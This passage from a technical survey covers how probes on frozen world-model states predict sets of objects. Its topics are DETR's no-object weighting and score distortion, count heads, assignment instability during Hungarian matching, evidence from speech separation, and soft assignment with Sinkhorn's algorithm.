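| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The effect on a count can be large. Suppose a probe has ten outputs, of which six have a true probability of 1 of being an object and four have a true probability of 0.1. The expected number of objects is 6.4. With w = 1, only the first six outputs pass the threshold, so the count is six. With w = 0.1, the other four score 0.53 each and also pass, so the count is ten.

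Slots that split an object cause a similar error. If two slots hold much the same information about one ball, a head that reads one slot at a time can't predict which of them the matching will choose. Each is matched to the ball about half the time, so p is 0.5, both scores are 0.91, and the probe reports two balls. With w = 1, both scores would be 0.5, right at the threshold, which is also a poor answer but does reflect the uncertainty.

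This distortion is easy to correct if the training loss is known. Raising the threshold to 1/(1 + w), or 0.91 for w = 0.1, accepts exactly the outputs with p above 0.5. Another option is to invert the formula to recover p from s. Both corrections assume that training has come close to the optimum.

Detector researchers had little reason to notice the problem, because average precision depends on how a detector ranks its outputs, and the formula raises all the scores without changing their order. Hess, Petersson and Svensson (2022), in *Object Detection as Probabilistic Set Prediction*, make this point about DETR and say that the low weight encourages artificially high confidence. At test time, Carion and colleagues replaced every "no object" answer with the output's next most likely category, which raised average precision by two points. Extra guesses at the bottom of the ranking can raise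 average precision but never lower it, whereas a probe that did the same would report K objects in every scene.

### How much the weight matters in practice

Carion and colleagues varied many parts of DETR but not this weight. The closest evidence comes from Hess and colleagues, who fine-tuned detectors with a loss that treats the set of objects as one random quantity and scores its probability. This loss resembles DETR's but doesn't down-weight the empty outputs. Hess and colleagues also split each detector's penalty into parts. The part for false detections sums −log(1 − s) over the outputs with no object, so a high-confidence false detection adds much more to the penalty than a low-confidence one.

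| Detector | Loss | False-detection penalty per image | Missed-object penalty per image | Average precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DETR | Earlier loss | 17.6 | 17.1 | 0.407 |
| DETR | Set probability | 3.1 | 25.0 | 0.389 |
| RetinaNet | Earlier loss | 10.1 | 7.2 | 0.362 |
| RetinaNet | Set probability | 2.6 | 35.1 | 0.361 |
| Faster R-CNN | Earlier loss | 12.9 | 14.4 | 0.373 |
| Faster R-CNN | Set probability | 3.3 | 48.1 | 0.326 |

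DETR's penalty for false detections fell by more than 80%, while its average precision fell slightly. Hess and colleagues believe that dropping the low weight contributed to the lower penalty. But the new loss also changed the matching and the box terms, and it required further training. The other two detectors had never used DETR's loss, and their penalties for false detections also fell, by about three quarters. The weight therefore probably explains only part of DETR's improvement, perhaps a small part. Penalties for missed objects rose for all three detectors, so the new loss made them less likely to report objects in general.

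*RYOPO* (2026) tests different weights for the whole classification term, relative to the position and shape terms, in a system that finds household objects and estimates their position and orientation. Raising the weight from 1 to 5 increased average precision for boxes from 86.9 to 90.8, but average precision for placement within 5 degrees and 5 centimetres fell from 21.9 to 19.1. Neither figure changed steadily, since a weight of 3 gave 85.8 and 14.6, and each setting was trained only once. Still, the experiment suggests that better detection can come with less accurate placement, which a probe's author should keep in mind when tuning the presence term.

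When a probe has about as many outputs as objects, w = 1 is the simplest choice. There is little imbalance to correct, and setting w = 1 lets you read the scores as probabilities.

### Presence inside the matching

DETR's matching ignores each output's no-object probability. In *ProbeAct*, Zhang and colleagues instead include the presence loss in the matching. Matching an output to an object rather than to padding then changes the total presence loss by log((1 − s)/s), where s is the output's presence score.

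In the three-output example this reverses the result. Keep the weight of 5 on position errors and count presence fully in the matching:

| Pairing | Position cost | Change from presence | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p1 with A, p3 with B | 0.75 | −0.81 | −0.06 |
| p1 with B, p2 with A | 2.50 | −3.58 | −1.08 |

The matching now uses p1 and p2, the two confident outputs, although p3 is almost on top of B. Training will move p2 a long way towards A and lower p3's presence score. DETR's rule would instead raise p3's score and lower p2's. It's not obvious which is better. Including presence keeps the matching consistent with the training loss and tends to keep the same outputs active, but early, accidental confidence can determine which outputs learn to describe objects.

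In *ProbeAct*, the weight β multiplies the presence loss for both real and empty entries, so it doesn't distort the scores as DETR's weight does, and the cut-off of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.5. But the true positions come from the simulator's list of objects of interest. A presence score in this probe is therefore the probability that an object matters to the task, so a bowl that the robot can ignore should count as empty space.

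3DETR uses different matching costs for its two scan datasets. For one, the cost includes the probability that a box contains any object. For the other, 3DETR sets both category terms to zero and matches boxes by geometry alone.

Newer detectors often have no "no object" category. Each category gets its own yes-or-no score, and an output is empty when all its scores are low. *DS-Det* (2025) describes binary cross-entropy as the standard classification loss for detectors of this type, and *HDINO* (2026) trains its main outputs with the focal loss. The focal loss multiplies each cross-entropy term by a power, usually the square, of the distance between the score and its target. The many empty outputs with low scores then add almost nothing to the loss, which reduces the imbalance without a fixed weight.

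The focal loss also distorts the scores. For a true probability of 0.1, the score that minimises the squared version is about 0.31. Without a class weight, though, the loss treats "present" and "absent" symmetrically, so a score of 0.5 still corresponds to a probability of 0.5. Counting scores above 0.5 therefore remains sound, even though the scores aren't reliable probabilities.

### Padding with zeros

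For DSPN, the step-by-step network from the previous two sections, the program pads the true set with all-zero vectors, as Kosiorek and colleagues describe. An output that represents no object therefore has to match a position of zero as well as a presence value of zero.

This affects uncertain outputs. Suppose an output's partner is an object at position y with probability p, and otherwise padding at zero. Under squared error, the output x minimises

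$$p\,(x-y)^2+(1-p)\,x^2,$$

and the minimum is at x = py. If the object is at 0.70 and p is 0.6, the output moves to 0.42. Its presence value of 0.6 is above the threshold, so the probe reports an object far from where the state indicates. DETR's loss avoids this by having no position term for empty outputs.

Zero may also be a real position. If coordinates are measured from the centre of a table, an object at the centre has the same coordinates as the padding, and only the presence value distinguishes them. Probes that use this format can at least leave the coordinates of padded entries out of the loss.

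### A separate head for the count

Kosiorek and colleagues avoided padding in their own network, TSPN. A small MLP takes the input's embedding and predicts a probability for each possible set size. They train it with cross-entropy on the true sizes. The set generator receives the true size during training and the MLP's prediction at test time. As the previous section reported, adding a similar MLP to DSPN nearly eliminated its counting errors on handwritten digits.

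A separate count head lets us test whether the state encodes how many objects there are independently of whether it encodes where they are. Presence scores mix these two questions. The count head needs no matching, so the assignment cannot affect its accuracy, and it has no class-imbalance weight to distort its predictions.

A predicted count N doesn't indicate which outputs to keep. TSPN generates exactly as many elements as its count head predicts, but an ordinary MLP probe always emits K outputs. The program would still need presence scores to rank them, and could then keep the N highest. This combination is fairly robust to the choice of the weight w, which changes the scores but not their ranking.

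The two heads can also disagree. If the count head predicts five objects but the sixth output has a presence score of 0.9, one of the heads is wrong, and the disagreement is a useful warning. If the count head treats each set size as a category, nothing in training teaches it to predict a size that never occurred there.

### Choosing the number of outputs

According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the maximum number of objects DETR can detect is set by its number of queries, the learned vectors from which it produces its outputs. K must therefore be at least as large as the largest M. How much larger it should be is an empirical question, and most of the measurements come from detectors trained end to end.

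In *Understanding differences in applying DETR to natural and medical images*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained a later version of DETR to find malignant lesions in mammograms. Images with lesions contained 1.10 on average. Performance improved as the number of outputs rose from 5 to 100, then levelled off or fell slightly up to 500. The share of lesions touched by at least one predicted box kept rising, but beyond 100 outputs, fewer of those boxes were among the ten with the highest scores in their image. This was because the extra outputs also detected more things that only looked like lesions, and some of these scored higher than the real ones.

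The best number of outputs depends on the data. *Dual DETRs for Multi-Label Temporal Action Detection* (2024) reports that 150, 25 and 96 outputs worked best on three video datasets. On the third, 96 was the largest number tried, so the best number may be higher.

A hundred outputs can help a detector find a single lesion because the outputs start from different places in the image, so having more of them widens the search. An MLP probe on a frozen vector doesn't search, and each extra output mainly adds weights to fit. With LeWorldModel's 192-number state and five properties per object, every output of a linear probe adds 965 parameters. A large surplus is therefore harder to justify for probes, and setting K to the largest number of objects in the data, or slightly above, is a reasonable start.

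Changing K also changes the loss. In *ProbeAct*'s formula, doubling K roughly doubles the presence part but doesn't change the position part, which has much the same effect as increasing β. Two probes with the same β but different K are therefore trained with different balances between presence and position.

Having more outputs than objects doesn't have to produce duplicates. Misra and colleagues tested 3DETR with and without non-maximum suppression, a clean-up step that deletes boxes overlapping a higher-scoring one. Average precision fell from 62.7 with it to 59.5 without it. For VoteNet, an older detector whose loss doesn't penalise repeated boxes, it fell from 60.4 to 10.7. But 3DETR's outputs exchange information before the final predictions are made. Carion and colleagues found that DETR's first layer, where outputs can't yet do this, produced more duplicates than the later ones. Outputs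 can't exchange information in a head that reads each slot separately, either.

### When objects outnumber outputs

When M is greater than K, the loss excludes unmatched objects. For example, if the scene with A and B also contains a third object, C, at 0.95, and a probe with two outputs emits 0.42 and 0.69, the Hungarian loss is 0.03. C does not affect the loss or its gradient.

When a probe has fewer outputs (K) than there are objects (M), the matching drops the objects that leave the smallest total loss, which tend to be the ones the probe predicts worst. If the score uses the same matching and averages only over matched pairs, too small a K can therefore make the reported position error look better. The share of objects found reveals this problem because it can't exceed K/M.

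A loss based on probability always penalizes having more objects than outputs. In the framework of Hess and colleagues, each output accounts for at most one object, so a scene with too many objects has zero probability and an infinite penalty. To keep the penalty finite, they add a second component for undetected objects, built from the outputs with presence scores below 0.1. This component can account for any number of objects, but each one adds a large penalty.

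Test scenes may also contain more objects than any training scene without exceeding K. DETR handled moderate increases well. It found all 24 giraffes in an artificial image, though no training image contained more than 13. Carion and colleagues also tiled copies of one object over a 10 × 10 grid and hid some of them at random. DETR found every copy when up to 50 were visible, but only 30 on average when all 100 were. These grids look nothing like ordinary photographs, so the misses may be due as much to the unfamiliar images as to the number of objects.

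Whether a probe's number of outputs can change after training depends on its design. The head of a slot probe applies the same weights to every slot, so it can handle more slots at test time if the slot model can supply them. 3DETR starts its outputs from points sampled from the scan, so Misra and colleagues could also change their number without retraining. A model trained with 64 outputs was less affected by such changes than one trained with 256, but its best result was lower.

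An MLP that reads a mixed vector, by contrast, has a fixed K. If no training scene has more than six objects, the head has never been trained to give seven high presence scores at once, so a drop in accuracy on scenes with more objects could come from the head alone. To test whether the frozen state holds more than six objects, the probe has to be trained on scenes that contain more than six.

### Recognising the failures

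Most counting failures are visible without any special measure, if someone looks at the presence scores. A probe that has learned nothing about presence gives every output the same score, which for an average of M objects is

$$s_0=\frac{M}{M+w(K-M)}.$$

| Setting | Score with w = 1 | Score with w = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 outputs, 7 objects | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| 10 outputs, 6.2 objects | 0.62 | 0.94 |

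With a threshold of 0.5, the probe in the first row always predicts an empty scene, under either weight. The probe in the second row always predicts ten objects. A probe that has learned nothing can therefore predict too few objects or too many, depending on K.

Users of DETR run into the first symptom. In the forum thread *Example DeTr Object Detectors not predicting after fine tuning*, Chris reported that a model trained on his own data predicted no boxes, even for its training images, and that the official demonstration gave the same result on his machine. Another user suspected too little training, because the demonstration ran for 10 epochs and a published model was trained for 100. This is a guess, but it fits the table. It is worth training for longer and checking whether the scores are still close to s₀ before concluding that a frozen state contains no objects.

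If the probe reports too many objects in every scene and the surplus outputs score between 0.5 and 0.9, the padding weight w is probably too low. Raising the threshold to 1/(1 + w) should reduce the count without retraining. If the surplus outputs instead score close to 1 and overlap real objects, raising the threshold won't help. The likely causes are a loss that allows copies, such as the Chamfer loss, or slots that split objects.

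The easiest failure to miss is a probe that predicts the same number of objects for every scene, because its average count can still be right. A probe that reports six objects for every CLEVR scene has an average count that is off by only 0.2, and its count is correct for every scene with six objects. Plotting the predicted count against the true count shows this failure as a flat line.

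## Assignments that change early in training

A probe whose outputs hardly differ between scenes may only need more training. Training with a matching loss can take a long time because the targets depend on the outputs. While the outputs are still close together, a small change in them can change which object each one is trained to predict.

In a scene with object A at 0.40 and object B at 0.60, a probe might output p1 = 0.49 and p2 = 0.51. Pairing p1 with A and p2 with B gives a total squared error of 0.0162, and the opposite pairing gives 0.0242, so training pulls p1 towards 0.40 and p2 towards 0.60. If nothing else affected the outputs, they would move apart and the pairing would never change. But the probe uses the same weights for every scene, and a step computed from other scenes might leave p1 at 0.51 and p2 at 0.49. Pairing p1 with B and p2 with A would then give the lower error,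 so a change of 0.02 in each output would have changed its target by 0.20.

If other scenes keep reversing the order, p1's target is A about half the time and B the other half. As with squared error in stored order, this draws p1 towards the midpoint, 0.50. The same conflict can arise within a single batch. Suppose two scenes have nearly identical states, and p1 is at 0.49 in one and 0.51 in the other, with p2 on the other side of 0.50 each time. The gradients for p1 are +0.18 and −0.18, so they cancel, and the two scenes together provide no training signal for p1.

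This deadlock usually ends by itself. Once p1 is the left-hand output slightly more than half the time, its average target is slightly left of the middle, which makes it the left-hand output even more often. Researchers disagree about how long the deadlock lasts and how much it harms the final result.

### Counting the changes

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *DN-DETR*, proposed a measure of assignment instability. After each epoch i, the program records for every output k the number of the object it is matched with, or −1 if there is none. Call this entry V. The instability for one image is the number of entries that differ from the previous epoch,

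$$IS^{i}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\big[V_k^{i}\neq V_k^{i-1}\big],$$

and the program averages it over all images. Li and colleagues used the COCO validation images, which contain 7.36 objects on average, so the highest possible value is 2 × 7.36 = 14.72. The factor of two arises because an object that moves to a previously empty output changes two entries, one for the output that loses it and one for the output that gains it.

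That ceiling assumes plenty of spare outputs. A probe with K outputs can't have more than K changes, whatever the number of objects. It is also useful to know what the measure would be if the assignments were drawn at random each time. An output then keeps its entry with probability (1 − M/K)² + M/K², and adding up the changes over all K outputs gives

$$2M-\frac{M(M+1)}{K}.$$

| Outputs | Objects | Highest possible value | Value for random assignments |
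| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 7 | 14 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 6 | 10 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A value of 5 would suggest fairly steady matching in a detector with 300 outputs, but random matching in a probe with six outputs and six objects.

Li and colleagues trained their detector, DN-DETR, and the one it builds on, DAB-DETR, for 12 epochs each and plotted the instability of their matching. DN-DETR's matching was clearly more stable. The two differ only in denoising, a training method designed to bypass the matching.

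### Teacher assignments against denoising

DETR needs about 500 epochs of training on COCO, while Faster R-CNN, an older detector, needs about 30. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection*, tested whether unstable matching is the reason DETR trains so slowly. They took a fully trained DETR as a teacher and recorded which of its outputs matched which object in every training image. They then trained a new DETR with these assignments instead of its own. To keep the teacher's assignments the same in every epoch, they switched off its random components, such as dropout.

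The student was ahead of an ordinary DETR in the first few epochs, but its advantage became insignificant after about 15. Sun and colleagues concluded that instability only partly explains the slow training. They attributed more of it to cross-attention, the component through which each output gathers information from the image. Cross-attention was still becoming more concentrated after 100 epochs.

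Li and colleagues used denoising, in which the training program copies the true boxes, perturbs them, and feeds them into the detector alongside the usual starting points. For a box centred at 0.40 with a width of 0.10, the perturbed centre lies between 0.38 and 0.42, and the width between 0.06 and 0.14. The program also replaces some category labels with wrong ones. The detector has to restore the original box and label. Since each perturbed copy comes from a known object, its target is fixed and needs no matching. The ordinary outputs still train with the Hungarian loss, and the copies are not used at test time.

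| Detector | Epochs | Average precision without denoising | With denoising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAB-DETR | 50 | 42.2 | 44.1 |
| DAB-DETR, finer image features | 12 | 38.0 | 41.7 |
| DETR | 300 | 40.6 | 42.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 12 | 37.9 | 38.4 |

With the finer features, 25 epochs of training with denoising gave a precision of 44.4, about the same as the 44.5 from 50 epochs without it. Li and colleagues infer that unstable matching had slowed training.

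The results show that denoising works, but they are weaker evidence that it works by stabilizing assignments. The usual setting of five perturbed copies per object adds about 37 targets per image to the roughly seven from matching, so the detector gets far more practice at predicting boxes. Li and colleagues also report that it learns to search closer to each starting point. Denoising improved Faster R-CNN by half a point as well, even though that detector has no one-to-one matching. Li and colleagues reply that Faster R-CNN still needs a rule for assigning objects, which denoising bypasses. But that rule compares box overlap with a fixed threshold, so the gain probably has little to do with unstable assignments. DETR-type detectors gain more, so stability may contribute there, but we can't tell how much.

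Sun and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of the assignments much better, because nothing else about the training changes. Its main limitation is that it compares only the first 25 epochs, a twentieth of DETR's usual training. The student's outputs also had to take on the roles of the teacher's outputs, which may not have suited the student's starting weights. Any resulting harm would hide part of the benefit of stable targets. A more decisive experiment would add denoising to a student that already has the teacher's assignments. If denoising works only by stabilising the matching, it should not improve that student.

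*Hierarchical Neural Collapse Detection Transformer for Class Incremental Object Detection* (2025) uses Li and colleagues' measure to show that a new detector's matching is more stable in its last layers, but leaves open how this affects training speed. *Beyond Hungarian* (2026) nevertheless says that matching is the main source of unstable training in DETR. All these detectors train end to end, so a change in assignment also disturbs the features used to compute the outputs. A probe avoids this part of the problem because it reads a frozen state.

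### Label switching in speech separation

Speech separation researchers have studied the same problem with simpler sets. Their networks take a recording of two people talking at once and produce two tracks, but nothing determines which speaker belongs on which track. Permutation-invariant training (PIT) computes the error for every possible pairing of tracks with speakers and trains on the lowest, which is the same as the Hungarian loss.

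In *Interrupted and cascaded permutation invariant training for speech separation*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2019) measured the share of recordings whose assignment changed from one epoch to the next. The share at times reached 20% during the first 35 epochs, and accuracy often dropped when the share jumped. From epoch 36, the share fell quickly and accuracy rose steadily.

They also trained the network with fixed assignments from several sources. The scores are improvements in signal-to-distortion ratio on validation recordings, in decibels, and higher is better:

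| Source of the assignments | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Louder speaker always on track 1 | 14.17 |
| Speakers grouped by voice, best version | 15.18 |
| PIT, chosen anew at every step | 16.17 |
| Fixed, recorded after 100 epochs of PIT | 17.31 |
| Fixed, recorded after 80 epochs of PIT | 17.66 |
| As above, followed by 100 more epochs of PIT | 17.99 |

For the two rows with recorded assignments, Yang and colleagues reset the network's weights and trained it from scratch for 100 epochs. Even assignments recorded after only ten epochs of PIT gave a better result than PIT alone. By the end of its own training, PIT's assignments differed from the best run's in just 1.4% of recordings. PIT had therefore found nearly the right pairing, and the loss in accuracy probably came from the earlier period, when its assignments were still changing. The loudness rule, the speech version of fixed-order matching,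 did worst.

This is almost the same experiment as Sun and colleagues', but here the benefit lasted to the end of training. Both results could be right, because DETR has other bottlenecks that may hide the effect, and Sun and colleagues looked only at the beginning of training. The speech result shows that early switching can lower a final score as well as delay reaching it.

Opinions differ on what causes the switching. *Single-channel speech separation using Soft-minimum Permutation Invariant Training* (2021) attributes it to the random initial weights, which make the errors of different pairings so similar that the correct pairing may not have the lowest error. Yousefi and Khorram (2019), in *Probabilistic Permutation Invariant Training for Speech Separation*, likewise call the early choices overconfident, and both papers replace them with soft assignments. Gao, Gu and Marsic (2021), in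 *Progressive Learning for Stabilizing Label Selection in Speech Separation with Mapping-based Method*, instead blame insufficient training of the early layers. They compared every epoch's assignments with those of the best model from the same run. In a network with one processing block, fewer than 10% differed, but in a network with six blocks, the assignments of the first 75 epochs were almost the reverse of the best model's.

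One remedy trains the network on the output of a randomly chosen layer in half of the steps, skipping the layers after it. On the larger of the two datasets tested, this raised a six-block network's score from 16.3 to 17.5 decibels.

However, with two tracks, reversing every assignment only exchanges the names "track 1" and "track 2", and the network separates the voices just as well. Assignments that disagree with the best model's in 95% of recordings are therefore closer to them than assignments that disagree in 50%. The same caution applies to an experiment in *Stabilizing Label Assignment for Speech Separation by Self-supervised Pre-training* (Huang, Chuang and colleagues, 2020). A network trained to separate voices and remove noise at the same time switched 89% of its assignments around epoch 40, yet it finished slightly ahead of a network trained only to separate voices, at 15.7 against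 15.6 decibels.

Huang and colleagues first trained a network to remove noise from single voices, then trained it to separate two voices. This greatly reduced the switching, and the network needed only 37 epochs on one dataset and 66 on the other to match the final accuracy that a network without pretraining reached in 100. Pretraining the network to recognise masked stretches of audio instead did not improve accuracy, so the network must first learn something relevant. A probe also starts from a trained representation, and its head has few layers. Huang and colleagues' results and those of Gao and colleagues both suggest that switching should be less of a problem for probes than it was for the detectors.

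### Matching costs that change less

Some remedies keep one-to-one matching but make the optimal pairing less sensitive to small changes. *Detection Transformer with Stable Matching* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) describes Stable-DINO, a detector that addresses instability between its successive layers, each of which makes its own predictions and gets its own assignments. The paper measures this instability as the share of objects whose matched output changes from one layer to the next.

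One explanation is that two imperfect outputs can compete for the same object. Suppose output 1 overlaps the true box with an IoU of 0.8 but gives the right category a score of only 0.4, while output 2 has an IoU of 0.5 and a score of 0.7. The usual loss pushes the matched output's score towards 1 and the other's towards 0. Training thus reinforces whichever match happened to be made, and the detector may learn to prefer accurate boxes in some images and confident scores in others.

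Liu and colleagues changed the target for the winner's score from 1 to roughly the square of its IoU. The target is 0.64 if output 1 wins, which raises its score, and 0.25 if output 2 wins, which lowers its score and makes it less likely to win again. They also changed the matching cost by multiplying each score by a factor that shrinks as the box gets worse. The new target raised average precision from 49.2 to 49.8, and the new cost raised it further to 50.2. They used the same random seed in all their experiments, so gains this small may partly be luck.

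They advise against matching by position alone. The position loss pulls the matched output towards its object but doesn't push other outputs away, so several outputs may end up nearly tied. The category score helps separate them by marking which output has been matched to the object so far. In a probe, the presence score can do the same if the matching includes it, as in *ProbeAct*.

The new target is less suitable for probes because it changes the meaning of the presence score. Training would lower the score of an output that places an object badly, even when the object's presence is clear, so the number of scores above 0.5 would no longer be a reliable count. Changing only the matching cost avoids this problem.

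Averaging the costs over time is another option. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Intrinsic Geometry for Query-based Tiny and Oriented Object Detector*, combine each layer's cost matrix with those of earlier layers,

$$\hat C^{\,s}=\eta\,\hat C^{\,s-1}+(1-\eta)\,C^{\,s},$$

and match on the average. The weight η on earlier costs is larger for outputs whose predictions have just changed a lot. A probe usually has only one layer of predictions, but it could average each scene's cost matrix over epochs instead. In the example at the start of this section, the correct pairing was cheaper by 0.008 before the outputs crossed and dearer by 0.008 afterwards. If the average had settled at the first value and η is 0.9, the outputs would have to stay crossed for seven epochs before the targets switched. This remains an untested extension of the method, and it would also delay any switch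 that corrects a mistake.

### Which remedies are safe for a probe

If the true labels reach the probe as input, and not only through the loss, the probe can predict the objects without reading them from the frozen state. Denoising comes closest to this because it feeds in perturbed copies of the true boxes during training. DETR's outputs exchange information, so Li and colleagues had to add an attention mask that hides the perturbed boxes from the ordinary outputs. Without the mask, average precision fell from 43.4 to 24.0 because the detector had learned to copy boxes that weren't there at test time.

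An MLP probe has no natural input for perturbed objects and no attention to mask. If perturbed positions were appended to the state, the probe could get within 0.02 of every object by copying them. A probe built like DETR's decoder could use denoising with a mask, but it would be much larger. Denoising can also hinder training later, once the probe's own outputs are more accurate than the perturbed copies. *Hausdorff Distance Matching with Adaptive Query Denoising for Rotated Detection Transformer* addresses this by matching the copies and the ordinary outputs to the objects together, so that only the matched copies keep their object as a target. On aerial images, this raised average precision from 74.6 to 75.9, and a version that kept the position loss for the unmatched copies reached 76.6.

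Teacher assignments are much easier to use. The researcher trains one probe, the teacher, with ordinary loss matching, records its assignments for the training scenes, resets the probe's weights, and trains again with those assignments fixed. Only the loss uses the assignments, so the second probe must still predict unseen scenes from the state alone. The teacher must have learned something first, because if its assignments are arbitrary, the second probe has the stored-order problem again. When comparing two world models, the researcher should train the probes for both in two rounds.

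For slots with accurate masks, mask matching keeps the pairs stable without a teacher. A probe that makes one prediction per image token could use a rule from Sun and colleagues, who let an image location match an object only if the location was inside the object's box. Locations don't move during training, so this rule excludes many possible switches from the start.

Starting the outputs far apart is an even simpler precaution. If a head with numbered outputs has initial biases of 0.25 and 0.75 instead of 0.49 and 0.51, the outputs must move 0.50 relative to each other before their targets switch.

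### Shared heads and numbered outputs

The two probe designs should show different patterns of switching. If a head reads one slot at a time, its outputs have no separate roles to swap. When the head learns to read position from one slot, it learns this for all of them, so the correct pairing begins to give the lowest loss in most scenes at about the same time. Instability should then fall quickly to near zero. If it stays high, the slots are a likely cause. For example, when two slots hold the same ball, the ball's assignment will keep switching between them.

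Slot Attention normally starts from random vectors, so running the frozen model again may put the same objects in different slots. The program would count this as switching even if the probe were perfect. Saving the slots once and reusing them in every epoch prevents this.

Numbered outputs have to develop roles, and many divisions of the work are equally good, so some switching early in training is normal, including wholesale exchanges like those in the speech networks. Some switching should also remain at the end. If output 1 has come to report the left-hand object and output 2 the right-hand one, a tiny change in the weights can reverse the pairing when one object is almost directly above the other. With two objects placed at random in a square of side 1, their horizontal positions are within 0.02 of each other in about 4% of scenes. These scenes lie close to the jump that the responsibility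 problem makes unavoidable, so longer training will narrow the region where switching occurs but can't remove it.

### Checking for an under-trained probe

The clearest warning for probes comes from *Learning the RoPEs*. *Learning the RoPEs* (2025) compares ways of encoding position in image networks, partly by how well they support the detection of objects in 3D. The researchers attached new prediction heads to pretrained networks and trained them with Hungarian matching. It was the only matching method they tried that found objects far from the centre of the image, but the results varied widely. They trained ten versions with three random seeds each, and three of the 30 runs got stuck and never recovered in 250,000 steps. The average overlap between predicted and true boxes for two of the affected versions was:

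| Version | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoPE-Mixed | 2.5% | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| Circulant-STRING | 56.7% | 59.0% | 13.1% |

Only the heads started from random weights, although training may also have changed the pretrained parts. Judged by seed 1 alone, RoPE-Mixed would have looked useless for locating objects, but with seed 2 it did about as well as the other version. The researchers report the best of the three runs.

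Taking the best run is reasonable for a probe too, if the question is whether the information can be read from the state at all. The best run should be chosen on validation scenes and scored on separate ones, and every model should get the same number of seeds. Three seeds may not be enough. If two-thirds of runs get stuck, as with RoPE-Mixed, every run will get stuck about 30% of the time with three seeds and 13% of the time with five. The spread across seeds is worth reporting along with the best score.

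Logging the assignments adds little overhead. After each epoch, the program runs the probe on the same set of about a thousand validation scenes, with dropout off, and counts the assignments that changed since the previous epoch. It helps to compare this count with the count expected from random assignments, and to count swaps between two objects separately from changes between an object and padding. Comparing each epoch with the best one, as Gao and colleagues did, shows whether the assignments are approaching a final state or just changing slowly. If the outputs are numbered, the program should first find the renumbering that gives the best overall agreement, so that a harmless exchange of roles doesn't count as a change.

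If the assignments are still changing when training stops, the researcher should train for perhaps twice as long, with a lower learning rate towards the end. Gao and colleagues saw assignment switching in the final layers of their deep network fade as the learning rate fell. Steady assignments don't prove that training succeeded, because a stuck probe may also keep its pairings. It is therefore worth varying the seed even when the logged assignments are steady.

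The most informative check is to repeat Yang and colleagues' experiment on the probe by recording its final assignments and retraining it with those assignments fixed. This takes a lot of compute for a detector but little for a small head trained on saved states. If accuracy on unseen scenes rises clearly, the original score understated what the state contains. If accuracy stays the same, and neither new seeds nor longer training change it, unstable matching is probably not limiting the probe.

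## Soft, repeated and matching-free assignments

Under one-to-one matching, a tiny change in two outputs can swap their targets. A soft assignment avoids this abrupt change by training each output on several objects, with weights that shift gradually as the outputs change. Some other methods keep hard pairs but match each object to several outputs, and others train a second network to choose the weights. Most of the evidence below comes from object detectors trained end to end, and none comes from probes on frozen states.

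### One-to-one matching with an entropy term

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving material from sources to destinations at the lowest total cost. For a probe with as many outputs as objects, each output supplies one unit of weight and each object receives one. Let P be the table of weights, in which entry (k, m) is the share of output k that goes to object m, and let C be the cost matrix. The softened matching problem is

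$$\min_{P\ge 0}\; \sum_{k,m} P_{km}\,C_{km} \;-\; \varepsilon H(P), \qquad H(P)=-\sum_{k,m}P_{km}\big(\log P_{km}-1\big),$$

where every row and every column of P must add up to 1. The entropy H is larger when the weight is spread more evenly, and the temperature ε determines how much spreading counts against cost. At ε = 0, some table of zeros and ones always reaches the minimum, and it is the Hungarian matching. *Unbalanced Optimal Transport* shows that this also holds with no-object padding, if the padding is one extra column that receives K − M units at a constant cost.

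For ε above zero, the program can use Sinkhorn's algorithm. It replaces each cost c by exp(−c/ε), then divides every row by its sum, every column by its sum, and so on until both sets of sums are close to 1. With the costs from the earlier scene (0.10 and 0.20 for p1, 0.30 and 0.60 for p2) and ε = 0.1, the weights develop as follows:

| Step | p1 to A | p1 to B | p2 to A | p2 to B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
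| exp(−c/0.1) | 0.368 | 0.135 | 0.050 | 0.002 |
| Rows scaled | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Columns scaled | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| Rows scaled again | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| After many rounds | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

After the first scaling, most of the weight from both outputs goes to A, the nearest object, so A receives 1.68 units and B only 0.32. Scaling the columns corrects this, and p1 ends up with most of its weight on B. The pairing with the lower total loss gets 73% of the weight.

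With two objects there is also a direct formula. If the two pairings' totals differ by Δ, the share w of the cheaper one satisfies

$$\frac{w}{1-w}=e^{\Delta/2\varepsilon}.$$

Here Δ is 0.20. At a temperature of 0.1, the ratio is e, which gives 73%. At 0.02, it is e⁵ (about 148), which gives 99.3%. The result depends only on Δ/ε, so multiplying all the costs by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten. A temperature copied from another paper is therefore useless unless the costs are on the same scale.

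### What the temperature does to training

Once the program has the weights, it holds them fixed and trains each output on the weighted sum of its errors. With squared error, this pulls the output towards the weighted average of the objects:

| Temperature | Average target of p1 | Gradient | Average target of p2 | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (Hungarian) | 0.700 | −0.40 | 0.400 | −0.60 |
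| 0.02 | 0.698 | −0.40 | 0.402 | −0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.619 | −0.24 | 0.481 | −0.76 |
| Very high | 0.550 | −0.10 | 0.550 | −0.90 |

The benefit is easiest to see when the outputs are close together. In the previous section's example, p1's target jumped from 0.40 to 0.60 when p1 and p2, at 0.49 and 0.51, swapped places. With a soft assignment, using squared error as the matching cost and ε = 0.01, the target moves only from 0.48 to 0.52. But the gradient on p1 also falls from 0.18 to 0.02, so part of the added stability comes from a weaker training signal.

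At a high enough temperature, the outputs never separate. Suppose two outputs can move freely, two objects are a distance D apart on a line, and squared error serves for both matching and training. The outputs settle at equal distances d on either side of the midpoint, where

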